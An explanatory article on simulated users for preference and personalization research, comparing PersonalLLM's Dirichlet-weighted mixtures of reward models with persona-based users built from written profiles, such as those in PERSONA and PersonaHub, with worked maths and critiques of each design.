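# Simulated users for preference data: mixtures of reward models compared with written personas

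## What is a simulated preference user, and why build one?

A simulated preference user is a program that takes the place of a person in judging a language model's output. Given a prompt and several possible responses, it returns the one that an imagined person would like best. Researchers build hundreds or thousands of these simulated users, mostly to study personalization, which means adapting a chatbot to each person's tastes. Some studies use real people instead, but personalization research needs more judgments per person than most studies collect, and it needs them on responses that do not exist until the research is under way.

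### From choices to scores

Much of the data on what people like in a chatbot consists of pairwise preferences, where a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers use many of these picks to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, higher for responses that people are more likely to choose. A reward model can score responses that no person has seen, and developers use those scores to train the chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

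The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has the score a and response B has the score b, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so a response scoring 5 beats one scoring 4 as often as a response scoring −2 beats one scoring −3. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a chance of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. To train the reward model, the developer adjusts it until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

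### What a single score leaves out

The formula has no term for who is choosing. Suppose that 80% of the picks for some prompt favour A over B. The best-fitting gap is then about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), whether each person picks A 80% of the time or four out of five people always pick A and the rest always pick B. Only the second case calls for personalization, but once the developer has pooled the picks, the scores are the same in both.

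*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but does not reach the reward model, including who is choosing. The paper proves that a reward model trained on pooled picks ranks responses by Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the alternatives. This ranking does not account for how much each person cares. The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four customers in five gain 1 point from the other content and the fifth gains 10 points from the grant information. The grant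 information is better on average, by 1.2 points per customer, but the reward model still ranks it lower because it loses four comparisons out of five.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured how poorly pooled preferences can represent an individual user. They treated eight reward models as users and checked how often each one's choice between two responses matched the majority's. Agreement ranged from 93% for the most typical user to 33% for the least typical. A reward model that learned the majority vote perfectly would therefore predict the least typical user's choices less accurately than random guessing.

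Personalization methods address this by taking the user as an input. The simplest version would train one reward model per person, but people won't answer thousands of questions before a chatbot becomes useful to them. Methods therefore use other people's choices to help interpret the few that a new user has made. Dong and colleagues tested this with new users who each supplied 30, 100 or 300 pairs. A method that had learned from earlier users came close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on one user's full data. Giving the new user the reward model of the most similar earlier user did little better than pooling everyone's data.

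Such a study needs many users, so the method can learn about each user from similar ones. It also needs many choices from each user, some for the method to learn from and others held back to test it.

### What real people have supplied

The best-known attempt to record the preferences of identifiable individuals is PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). In November and December 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models. Each participant first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI should behave, then held about six conversations on topics of their own choosing. For the opening prompt, they saw up to four responses from different models and rated each on a slider, recorded as a score from 1 to 100. In later turns they rated two responses at a time. The dataset contains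 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses, each linked to a participant's profile.

The participants disagreed, and in the American sample even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of ranking first when it appeared with three others. PRISM also combines ratings, several responses per prompt and a survey. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on tracking users whose preferences shift, calls it the only public dataset with all three. However, every participant was an English-speaking crowdworker, and the sample skews White, Western and educated.

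For personalization, the problem is how little data each person provides. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, put PRISM's median at 19 comparisons per participant, where one comparison is a set of two to four responses. Researchers can get more data by splitting the sets into pairs. A typical participant's six opening sets of four yield 36 pairs and thirteen later sets of two yield 13, for a total of about fifty, many of them overlapping. The conversion that *P-GenRM* (2026) describes drops pairs whose ratings differ by less than 10%, because a slight difference on a slider may mean nothing. *Drift* (2025) considers human datasets of this size too small to train a reliable reward model for each person, and its experiments begin with a synthetic set that has 7,645 examples per persona.

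Another gap in PRISM is that participants wrote their own prompts, so no two of them judged the same responses, and a difference between two people's ratings may only reflect what they asked. The newer Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang and colleagues collected, partly fills this gap because it has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. It covers 3,603 people in five countries, with a median of 67 comparisons each.

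The same paper found that the responses in older collections are too similar to each other, which is a subtler defect. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the ordinary way, only 15% of the sets, averaged over 21 models, included one that expressed traditional values. In the other sets, a person who preferred such a response could not show it. Asking a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

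A recorded dataset, however large, can't show what its raters would think of a new response. A personalization method usually writes new responses or changes the model that writes them, while the raters judged other responses, possibly years ago. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) criticizes PRISM on these grounds, arguing that because its feedback came from real respondents, nobody can test a new model on them under the same conditions. That is slightly too strong, because *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) went back to the original participants two years later and got 530 of them, about a third, to judge four models. The session took 52 minutes on average at £12 an hour, or roughly £5,500 in pay for one round, before the other costs of running the study. Every further version of a method would need another round, with fewer people likely to come back each time. Asking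 real people about new responses is therefore possible, but hardly practical as a routine step in developing a method.

### Two ways to make a stand-in

A simulated user is always available and doesn't get tired. Researchers build simulated users in two main ways, and a single prompt can show the difference. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Columbia University, includes the prompt "What to try in Italy?" Every simulated user chooses from the same fixed list of four responses, called the shared response set. One response recommends pizza in Naples, another shopping in Milan, another the architecture of the Duomo and the last the history at the Colosseum. None of them is wrong, and sensible people would choose differently.

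PersonalLLM introduced the mixture user, which scores each of the four responses with a weighted sum of several existing reward models' scores. The user chooses the response with the highest total. A different set of weights makes a different user, who may well choose Milan instead of Naples.

A persona user starts from a written profile, such as that of a retired history teacher who plans her holidays around museums and hates queues. A language model acting as judge reads the profile, the prompt and the four responses, and picks the response she would prefer, perhaps the one about the Colosseum. Castricato and colleagues produced 1,586 similar profiles, modelled on American census data, and 317,200 pairs of responses with a preference for each pair.

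Both procedures produce the same kind of record, a prompt with a choice attached, and a personalization method can learn from either without information about its source. The procedures differ in what the researcher knows about the user. For a mixture user, the researcher knows the exact weights on the reward models that determine its choices, but the user has no biography, and there may be no kind of person with that taste. A persona user has a written biography, and its taste depends on how the judge interprets that biography.

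### What the stand-ins are for

Researchers put simulated users to three uses, and it helps to keep them apart because a population that suits one can fail at another.

Simulated users are most often used for testing. A simulated user reveals a few choices, the method being tested adapts to them, and the same user then scores the method's output. Zollo and colleagues used 1,000 test users and a background population of 10,000 more, among whom a method could look up users with similar tastes. Each background user had a history of 50 prompts, making half a million records in total, which would be very expensive to collect by surveying real people. Kirk and colleagues note that published research typically tests preference-learning methods on simulated users rather than on the people they are meant for.

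Simulated users also produce training data. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) trained software to rewrite fact-checking explanations to suit the reader. Instead of paying people to choose between explanations, it gave a language model the profiles of various readers, had the model choose, and trained the rewriter on those choices. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) took the profiles that PRISM's 1,500 participants had written about themselves and had the language model GPT-4o choose between responses on their behalf. GPT-4o judged each pair of responses as 50 of the participants, which gave about 110,000 choices. That is only about 3% of the choices needed for every participant to judge every pair.

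The most ambitious use of a simulated user is to predict real preferences, either which chatbot the public will like or what one particular customer wants. The second is harder to predict. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their returning participants, the simulated users came close to the real overall ranking of the four models but were far worse at reproducing individual preferences.

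### Heterogeneity, control and realism

Comparing mixture users with persona users requires three standards. Heterogeneity is how much users in a population differ in their preferences. Control is how precisely a researcher can set the users' preferences and vary one thing about the users without changing the rest. Realism is how closely the users' choices match those of real people, either across a population or person by person.

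Testing depends above all on heterogeneity and control. If all users want the same thing, one reward model is right for everyone, and the test can't show whether a personalization method works. Dong and colleagues saw this in a real dataset of choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Its five annotators each agreed with the majority at least 81% of the time, and most of the personalized methods scored about the same as the pooled one. Control lets a tester know the correct answer in advance, repeat the experiment, and find out which feature of the users makes a method fail.

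Control can make simulated users less realistic, though. Dong and colleagues point out that synthetic preference data are perfectly consistent by construction. They doubt that people asked the same question twice would score above 0.9 for reliability, where 1 is perfect. A method that works very well on simulated users may therefore work badly on people who sometimes contradict themselves.

For prediction, realism matters far more than heterogeneity or control. More heterogeneity is no advantage if the real public mostly agrees, and being able to set a user's tastes is of little help to someone trying to find out what those tastes are. The requirements for training data fall in between. The data need enough variety to teach a model that users differ, and control helps to cover rare tastes. But a model trained on simulated choices also learns any systematic error in them. In *Re-Centering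 Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), people compared personalized responses with generic ones and judged the personalized response no better in 54.6% of cases, though language models acting as judges widely rated it higher. A chatbot trained on the language models' judgments would learn to personalize in ways that its users do not value.

It is harder to say how much realism a test needs. In PersonalLLM, Zollo and colleagues offer a challenging environment for developing methods, and do not claim a "high-fidelity depiction of human behavior". They compare it to ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that researchers long used to measure progress in image recognition. They argue that telling 120 breeds of dog apart is not a realistic task for a vision system, but that methods that got better at it also got better at real applications.

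The comparison with ImageNet is fair on difficulty but weaker on realism, because ImageNet's photographs show real dogs, while a mixture user's preferences don't belong to any real person. For the test to be useful, the method that does best on simulated users must also do best on real ones. That can be true even if no simulated user resembles a living person, but showing it requires evidence from real users, which ImageNet's record cannot provide.

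## How does a mixture of reward models become a population of users?

A mixture user in PersonalLLM consists of ten numbers, one weight for each of ten base reward models. All users share the same prompts, responses, and base model scores for those responses. Zollo and colleagues had to collect this material only once and can now create any number of users by drawing new weights.

### Prompts, responses and scores

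Zollo and colleagues began with 37,919 prompts from public datasets. Two of the datasets come from Anthropic and one, HelpSteer, from Nvidia. The remaining prompts come from a test for reward models described in *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). The researchers removed every prompt longer than 2,400 characters, because most reward models accept only a limited amount of text, and drew 10,402 of the rest at random. Of those, 78% come from Anthropic's datasets. The researchers kept 1,000 prompts for testing personalization methods and left the other 9,402 for training.

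Eight of the strongest language models of 2024 then answered every prompt: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Command R+, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. Older preference datasets often pair a good response with a bad one, and nearly everyone picks the good one. When all eight responses are good, the choice should depend more on taste. The researchers capped each response at 512 tokens, roughly 400 words, which would cut off longer answers.

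This design works best with open-ended prompts, but some of the prompts aren't open-ended. The paper prints one example in full, "What are 5 words that rhyme with cat?" All eight responses include "hat" and "mat". GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus give the same five words in the same order, and differ only in whether a sentence introduces the list. A user's choice here can express little beyond a taste in formatting. Zollo and colleagues found that their users disagreed less on prompts beginning with "who", "when" or "where" than on prompts containing words such as "imagine" or "poem". They count this variety as an advantage because a personalization method also has to learn which prompts leave no room for personalization.

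Each of ten reward models scored all 83,216 responses, for a total of 832,160 scores. The researchers ran each model on one response at a time because many reward models give slightly different scores when they process several together. They avoided using GPT-4 to judge the responses because it is expensive and its developer can change it without notice. The ten reward models are all open, so another laboratory can download them and score new responses in the same way.

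### From ten scores to one preference

Write x for the prompt, y for a response, RM_b(x, y) for the score from base reward model b, and w_b for the weight that a user gives to that model. The user's own score for the response is

R(x, y) = Σ w_b · RM_b(x, y)

where the sum runs over the ten base models. No weight is negative and the ten weights add up to 1, so R is a weighted average.

The question about what to try in Italy shows how changing the weights can change a user's choice. Suppose one reward model scores pizza in Naples at 2 and shopping in Milan at 1, while another scores Naples at 0 and Milan at 4. (These scores are invented.) A user who gives the first model a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1 scores Naples at 1.8 and Milan at 1.3, and chooses Naples. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, Naples gets 1.4 and Milan gets 1.9, so the user chooses Milan.

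Each user has the same weights for every prompt, so the population can include someone who wants short recipes but long history lessons only if a base model, or a combination of base models, already scores short recipes and long history lessons higher. The formula also contains no randomness, so these users are perfectly consistent.

Weighted sums of rewards were in use before PersonalLLM. In multi-objective training, a developer who wants a language model to serve several goals combines a reward function for each goal, with weights that set the balance between them. *Rewarded Soups* (2023) belongs to this line of work, as does Personalized Soups, a related method that, as Zollo and colleagues describe it, divides preferences into a few easily observed dimensions and merges models trained on each. PersonalLLM instead uses the weighted sum to simulate a user, and the model that has to satisfy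 that user is obtained separately. Zollo and colleagues compare this to research on recommender systems, which has long used simulated rewards in place of shoppers and viewers.

The weights in PersonalLLM are also harder to interpret than a weight on a single quality such as brevity, because a general-purpose reward model's score already combines whatever qualities were preferred in its training data.

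### Drawing the weights at random

To make a population, the researchers draw many sets of ten weights, with each set adding up to 1. They use the Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of dividing a whole into random shares. Its concentration parameter, α, controls how uneven the shares tend to be.

A repeated lottery can produce such shares. Each of the ten base models starts with α tickets, where α can be a fraction. Each round draws a ticket at random, puts it back, and adds one whole new ticket for the model that won. After many rounds, each model's proportion of the tickets settles, and those ten proportions are one user's weights. Restarting the lottery produces the next user.

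When α is 0.05, the ten models begin with half a ticket between them. The winner of the first round then holds 1.05 of the 1.5 tickets, or 70%, and will probably keep winning. Most users therefore end up with nearly all their weight on one or two models. When α is 100, the lottery begins with 1,000 tickets and adding one more makes almost no difference, so every model finishes with close to a tenth of the weight. When α is 1, all possible divisions of the weight are equally likely.

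The distribution is called symmetric when every model has the same α, as in PersonalLLM. Each model's weight then averages one tenth across the population, whatever α is. Changing α only changes how individual users divide their weight.

A common measure of how concentrated a user's weights are is the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if one model has all the weight and 0.1 if ten models share it equally. The lottery gives its expected value almost directly. If a user's weights are w_1 to w_10, two draws with those probabilities pick the same model with probability Σ w_b². In the lottery, any two draws have the same chance of matching, however early or late they come, so it is enough to work out the chance for the first two. After the first draw, the winning model holds α + 1 tickets out of 10α + 1. For any number of models B, therefore,

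E[Σ w_b²] = (α + 1) / (Bα + 1)

Dividing 1 by this value roughly estimates how many base models effectively make up a typical user, because n equal weights have a sum of squares of 1/n. For ten models, the table gives both figures and the share of users who put more than half their weight on a single model, which can also be calculated from the distribution.

| α | Expected sum of squared weights | Equivalent number of equally weighted models | Users with more than half their weight on one model |
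|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 1.1 | over 99% |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 77% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 5.5 | 2% |

Zollo and colleagues examined populations at the three lowest values of α and used 0.05 for their experiments. They warn that users cluster very tightly around the base models when α is too low, as they observed at 0.01. Judging by the table, 0.05 only partly avoids this. At that setting, 38% of users give one model more than nine tenths of their weight, and a typical user amounts to about 1.4 reward models. PersonalLLM's background population of 10,000 users is closer to ten groups with some variation inside each than to 10,000 separate tastes. A personalization method could therefore do well by working out which of the ten models a new user mostly follows, which is probably easier than learning real people's tastes.

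### What α does to disagreement

When a user compares two responses, A and B, each base model b has a gap d_b, which is its score for A minus its score for B. The user's gap is Σ w_b·d_b, and the user prefers A when this is positive. Averaged over many users, the gap equals the plain average of the ten base models' gaps, because every model has the same average weight.

The spread around that average depends on α. A single Dirichlet weight has a variance of (1/B)(1 − 1/B)/(Bα + 1). Two different weights have a covariance of −(1/B²)/(Bα + 1), which is negative because weight given to one model is unavailable to another. Putting these into the usual formula for the variance of a sum gives

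Var(Σ w_b·d_b) = [ (1/B) Σ d_b² − ((1/B) Σ d_b)² ] / (Bα + 1)

The part in square brackets is the variance of the gap across the base models. The users' variance is therefore the base models' variance divided by Bα + 1. With ten models, the divisor is 1.1 at α = 0.01, 1.5 at α = 0.05 and 2 at α = 0.1. The divisor is always greater than 1, so the users' score gaps vary less than the base models' do.

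Suppose that six of the ten models score A one point above B and the other four score it one point below. The average gap is 0.2 in favour of A. At α = 0.05, 61% of users prefer A, close to the 60% of models that do. The share rises to 75% at α = 1 and 98% at α = 10. As α rises, users' gaps cluster around 0.2 until almost no users share the four models' preference for B. Zollo and colleagues describe this change by saying that preferences become "unimodal" at large α. A researcher can use α to choose how much of the base models' disagreement carries over to the users, but getting more disagreement than the base models have requires different base models.

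### Tastes that no weights can produce

Some preferences are missing from a mixture population at every value of α. If all ten base models score A above B, every gap d_b is positive. No weight is negative, so every user's gap is also positive and every user prefers A. For example, if all ten models score the friendly version above the dry one in some set of responses, no user will prefer the dry version, even in a population of a million.

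How often this happens depends on how much the base models agree. Zollo and colleagues selected models that perform well on RewardBench, which may have made the models more alike. RewardBench tests a reward model on pairs of responses, one known to be better, and measures how often the model gives that one the higher score. Four of PersonalLLM's ten models appear in the top twenty that Lambert and colleagues list. On the easier chat questions, these four pick the better response 96.9% to 99.4% of the time. Any two of them therefore agree on at least 94.7% of those pairs, because even if they never made the same mistake, their errors would cover at most 5.3%.

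PersonalLLM's responses are all supposed to be good, however, and Zollo and colleagues expected reward models that agree when comparing a good response with a bad one to differ when comparing two good ones. The harder chat questions in RewardBench give this some support. Each pairs two responses that look similar, but one follows the instruction less well or answers a slightly different question. The same four models score between 50.7% and 65.1% on these questions, where guessing would score 50%, so they have plenty of room to disagree. But each question has a better answer, so when two models disagree, one of them is wrong. Some of the variety among mixture users may come from such mistakes and not reflect anything a person would want.

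The resulting users share some tastes. For 1,000 users at α = 0.05, Zollo and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on each user's most and least preferred responses to find which features predicted the choice. Users tended to like responses with educational value and dislike very formal ones, though by different amounts, so few users in this population would enjoy formal prose. Length and bulleted lists had no such uniform effect.

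Averaging also makes it hard for a compromise to win. Suppose there are three base models and four suggestions for a day in Italy. Suggestions A, B and C each focus on one activity, and D includes a little of everything.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pizza | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B: shopping | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C: architecture | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D: some of each | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

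No user ranks D first, whatever their weights, even though every model ranks it second. A user with weights w_1, w_2 and w_3 scores the first three responses at 3w_1, 3w_2 and 3w_3. Because the weights add up to 1, the user scores D at 0.9, and at least one weight is one third or more. At least one of the first three responses therefore scores 1 or more, which beats D.

If D's scores rise from 0.9 to 1.5, each model still ranks it second, but D wins for any user whose weights are all below one half, because 3w_1, 3w_2 and 3w_3 are then all below 1.5. A mixture can therefore produce a user whose favourite is not the favourite of any base model. The share of such users depends heavily on α. With three models, it is 25% at α = 1 but only about 0.3% at α = 0.05, although D now has the highest average score of the four by a wide margin. At a very large α, every user would choose D. PersonalLLM's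 usual setting is therefore poorly suited to testing whether a method can serve people who prefer a balanced answer.

### Why the scale of the scores matters

So far, this section has assumed that a point from one reward model is worth the same as a point from another. In principle, the Bradley–Terry formula gives all reward models a common unit because it ties every gap between scores to a fixed probability, but the size of the gaps also depends on training. For instance, a model trained on clear-cut choices may learn larger gaps than one trained on choices that people found difficult. Lambert and colleagues compared reward models' scores on RewardBench and found that both the magnitude and the distribution differed from model to model.

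Only some of these differences affect a mixture user's choices. Few of the models in RewardBench have scores centred on zero, but this doesn't change which response a user picks. If one model added 100 points to every score, the totals for all eight responses would rise by the same amount and the user would make the same choice. Multiplying a model's scores by ten can change the choice, because it also multiplies the gaps between those scores.

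Suppose nine models score A one point above B, while the tenth scores B higher. If the tenth model's gap is also one point, only users who give that model more than half their weight choose B. If its gap is ten points, a weight just over 1/11, or about 9%, is enough. At a weight of 0.1, for example, the other nine models add 0.9 points in A's favor and the tenth adds 1 point in B's. Raising the gap from one point to ten increases the share of users who choose B from about 9% to about 18% at α = 0.05, and from 0.2% to 42% at α = 1. The low α that PersonalLLM uses therefore limits the effect of scale, because it tends to put most of a user's weight on one model, and a user who follows a single model ranks the responses in the same order at any scale.

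The usual remedy is to standardize the scores before adding them, by subtracting each model's average score and dividing by the standard deviation of its scores, a measure of their spread. The PersonalLLM paper doesn't describe this step, and its formula adds the reward models' raw scores. If the released users follow that formula exactly, their weights don't reliably show which models most affect their choices, and the 91% of users who give one model more than half their weight may not all follow that model.

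The spread among the eight responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts, is a better divisor for standardizing a reward model's scores than the spread over the whole dataset. A reward model may give low scores to every response to a difficult question and high scores to every response to an easy one. This increases the spread over the whole dataset without affecting any choice, because a user only compares responses to the same prompt.

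The scale of the reward models' scores also affects evaluation results. Zollo and colleagues judge a personalization method by the average score users give its responses and by how often users prefer those responses to GPT-4o's (the win rate). Users who follow a reward model with widely spread scores can dominate the average. The win rate counts every user equally, so it is the safer measure unless the scores are standardized.

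### The ten base reward models

All ten models are available on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The table lists each model, the account that published it, and the family of language models it was built on.

| Reward model | Published by | Started from |
|---|---|---|
| oasst-rm-2-pythia-6.9b-epoch-1 | OpenAssistant | Pythia |
| oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b-epoch-2.5 | OpenAssistant | Pythia |
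| reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2 | OpenAssistant | DeBERTa |
| RM-Gemma-2B | weqweasdas | Gemma |
| RM-Gemma-7B | weqweasdas | Gemma |
| RM-Mistral-7B | weqweasdas | Mistral |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT-GSHF-v0 | hendrydong | Mistral |
| reward-model-Mistral-7B-instruct-Unified-Feedback | Ray2333 | Mistral |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | sfairXC | Llama 3 |
| beaver-7b-v1.0-cost | PKU-Alignment | LLaMA |

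Judging by their names alone, the ten reward models overlap a good deal. Two accounts published six of them, and three started from Mistral. The two Gemma models differ mainly in size or version, as do the two Pythia models. FsfairX and the Mistral model for RAFT may also be related, since Zollo and colleagues credit FsfairX to the paper that introduced RAFT, a training method. Models from the same developer often share training data too, but the PersonalLLM paper doesn't list the data behind each model, so the extent of that overlap is uncertain.

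Overlap reduces the number of distinct tastes and gives some tastes more users than others. If three models always ranked responses identically, they would act as a single model with an average weight of 30%. In the worst case, each of the two accounts with three models would contribute only one taste, leaving six. Among users who each follow a single model, the chance that two random users share a taste would then be 22%, compared with 10% for ten distinct models. The real figure is presumably between these. A researcher could estimate it by checking how often each pair of models picks the same favourite among the eight responses.

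The last model in the table, unlike the others, is a cost model. According to its model card, PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, the developers trained it on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset for use in a training method called Safe RLHF. That method uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. A higher cost means a more harmful response, and zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. The card doesn't explain the direction of the scores, but this reading fits its one example, in which the reply "Hello! How can I help you today?" gets −10.75.

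PersonalLLM's formula treats a high score from any base model as good, and the paper doesn't mention reversing the sign of the cost model's score. If the formula is applied as written, a user with all their weight on the cost model prefers the response it scores as most harmful. Under the symmetric Dirichlet distribution, each of the ten models has the largest weight for a tenth of users on average, so the cost model would have the largest weight for about 1,000 of the 10,000 background users.

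The consequences are probably less alarming than they sound, because developers trained the eight response-writing models to avoid harmful content. Most of the responses are likely to be safe, and a user who follows the cost model would choose the least safe of eight safe answers. When the prompt asks for words that rhyme with "cat", that choice would depend on small score differences that have little to do with harm or any recognizable taste.

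The sign of the cost model's scores still matters for measuring heterogeneity. If nine models prefer the more careful of two responses but the cost model scores the less careful one higher, some users will choose the less careful one. Reversing the sign might make the users unanimous. Part of the disagreement in PersonalLLM could therefore come from counting harm as a benefit. Researchers who build their own users from these ten models can rule this out by multiplying the cost model's scores by −1 before combining them with the other models' scores.

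## How does a written profile become a user?

To make a persona user, a researcher needs a profile, a judge and a way to record the judge's answer, which may be a choice or a score for each response. The profile may come from a census file, a web page or a series of social media posts, or a language model may invent it. The researcher repeats the judgment over many questions to build one user's record of choices, then uses a new profile for each additional user.

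This procedure does not train the judge. All the users in a population are the same language model reading different texts, so they differ only as far as the texts affect the model's choices. Each added persona also requires the model to judge every response again, while an added mixture user needs only new weights. With 500 personas and eight responses to each of PersonalLLM's 1,000 test prompts, the model has to produce four million scores.

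### Four grades of profile

Profiles vary greatly in how much they contain. The table describes one invented person, the retired history teacher from the Italian example, at four levels of detail.

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Stated preference | Prefers short, factual answers. |
| One-line persona | A retired history teacher who loves museums. |
| Structured profile | Age: 68. Sex: female. Education: master's degree. Employment: retired. Openness: high. Extraversion: low. Religion: Methodist. Quirk: corrects the dates on plaques. |
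| Narrative persona | I taught history in Dayton for thirty-one years, in the building where I had gone to school. My husband couldn't stand museums, so I was sixty before I saw Florence. I spent most of that morning in a queue, and I've booked ahead ever since. |

A longer profile gives the judge more evidence, but also more room for interpretation. Suppose the judge has to choose between pizza in Naples, shopping in Milan, the Duomo and the Colosseum. The stated preference doesn't help, because all four suggestions are short. Based on the one-line persona, the judge would choose the Colosseum. The life story supports the same choice, unless the judge decides that a woman who has remembered a queue for that long would avoid one of the most crowded sights in Italy.

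A profile leaves the least to interpret when it states the user's preferences directly. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) builds each user from three choices: answers that a schoolchild could follow or that only a PhD student in the field could follow, concise answers or very informative ones, and a friendly, witty style or an unfriendly one. The combinations make a population of eight users. The design guarantees that some of them disagree on all three choices, though probably few real people would ask for an unfriendly chatbot.

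GPT-4 judged the responses and was given only one of the three preferences at a time. To compare two responses for a whole user, the researchers gave a response 1 point for each dimension it won, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and added the points. A response that is better on expertise and style but too long for the user gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and wins. This scoring resembles a mixture user with three equal weights, except that a narrow win on one dimension counts as much as a large one.

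For each prompt, a language model wrote two responses while following the stated preference, and GPT-4 picked the better one. Jang and colleagues then added a neutral response and a negative one, and trained their reward model on four comparisons per prompt. GPT-4 decided only one of these, the comparison between the two responses that followed the preference. The researchers assumed the results of the other three based on how they had produced the responses.

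One-line personas come in far larger numbers. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Chan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes PersonaHub, a collection built from web pages. The researchers showed a language model a page and asked who is likely to read, write, like or dislike it. A page from a mathematics textbook might produce a particular sort of mathematician. This method rarely produces some kinds of people, such as young children, so the researchers also asked the model who would be in a close relationship with each persona. For example, a persona of a nurse at a children's hospital can lead to a persona of one of her patients. They repeated this step up to six times and removed near-duplicates, which left 1,015,863,523 personas, mostly one or two sentences long. They released 200,000 at first.

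PersonaHub was designed to get more varied synthetic data out of a language model. For example, the model writes a different mathematics problem for a linguist than for a nurse. For this purpose, the personas don't need to match a real population, and nothing in the procedure makes them match one. They also don't need to include anything about taste in responses. When Zollo and colleagues drew 500 PersonaHub personas to compare with their mixture users, the judge had to guess from each description what that person would like to read.

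### PERSONA's structured profiles

The structured profiles in PERSONA, the dataset by Castricato and colleagues, are based on real people's survey answers. Ordinary census tables give totals, such as the number of retired Americans and the number born in the Philippines, but seldom how many are both. The researchers therefore used the Public Use Microdata Sample of the American Community Survey, in which each record holds one respondent's answers. They sampled attributes from these records to build demographic profiles, used GPT-4 to check each profile for consistency, and replaced the roughly 8.5% of combinations that failed. The check catches absurdities, such as a child with a very large salary, but it may also remove unusual combinations that exist in real people.

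A census record contains nothing about temperament or values, so the researchers took the rest of the profile from other sources. They drew scores for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) using probabilities from a standard psychological questionnaire. They took core values, quirks and mannerisms from a list they had compiled by hand. GPT-4 then filled in open-ended categories such as lifestyle. The finished profile has up to 33 attributes, with blanks for any that don't apply.

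One of the 1,586 profiles describes a 73-year-old woman born in the Philippines. She is a retired manager and a Democrat, with an income of $178,900, extremely high openness and low agreeableness. She gardens, and uses her hands when she talks. Another describes a 10-year-old girl in third grade who hums while she concentrates and is too young to have political views. The profiles include children because the population is modelled on the census. GPT-4 therefore has to choose which answer to a controversial question a third-grader would prefer, though few researchers studying chatbot users would survey children that young.

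The added traits are also less trustworthy than the census ones. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) argues that real-world datasets are too fragmented for reconstructing complete, realistic people. In PERSONA, the relationship between age and income can come from real records, but how either relates to a fondness for gardening depends on the researchers' lists and what GPT-4 generates as typical.

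### How PERSONA makes its pairs

Castricato and colleagues took their questions from the opening prompts of PRISM's 8,011 conversations. They dropped any prompt that had no question mark, had fewer than five words, or that GPT-4 labelled uncontroversial. They used 3,000 of the remaining 3,868 prompts for training and held out the other 868. They then assigned prompts to personas at random, which prevents a model from using the topic to guess a persona's group. In PRISM, people chose their own topics, so a model could learn which group usually asks about a topic and answer to suit that group without learning anything about the individual.

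To create each preference pair, GPT-4 first answers the prompt without seeing any profile. The researchers treat this generic response as an answer for the average user. GPT-4 then reads the profile, criticizes the response from that person's point of view and rewrites it. The rewrite must be subtle and not refer directly to the person's attributes. The dataset records the rewrite as the preferred response and the generic one as the rejected response.

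The researchers assume that the persona would prefer the version written for them, so they label each pair without asking a judge to choose. To check this assumption, they had GPT-4 play the persona and choose, and it picked the rewrite 96% of the time. If that rate holds across the dataset, GPT-4 would disagree with about 12,700 of the 317,200 labels.

The total comes from 200 pairs per persona. Of these, 150 use training prompts (100 for learning the persona's preferences and 50 for testing), and the other 50 use held-out prompts. Researchers can therefore test a personalization method separately on familiar and unfamiliar prompts.

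With a rewrite, every persona has at least one response aimed at them, which avoids the sameness that Zhang and colleagues found in ordinary answers. But the personas then never choose from a shared set of responses. Two personas share about ten prompts on average, and even on those each has a different rewrite. If the gardener's preferred answer differs from the third-grader's, that may only be because GPT-4 never gave the gardener the other one. PersonalLLM's mixture users do choose from a shared set, so a researcher can count how often two of them agree.

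The preferred response in each pair is also meant to be the shorter one, whoever the persona is. The critique instructions, which the paper prints in full, always include the sentence "The demographic prefers short answers", and the rewrite instructions require fewer tokens than the original. The researchers presumably wanted to stop rewrites from winning merely by being longer, and Jang and colleagues cite several studies in which chatbots trained on human feedback favour wordy answers. However, if GPT-4 always followed the length instructions, a program that picked the shorter response would predict every label in the dataset without using the profiles.

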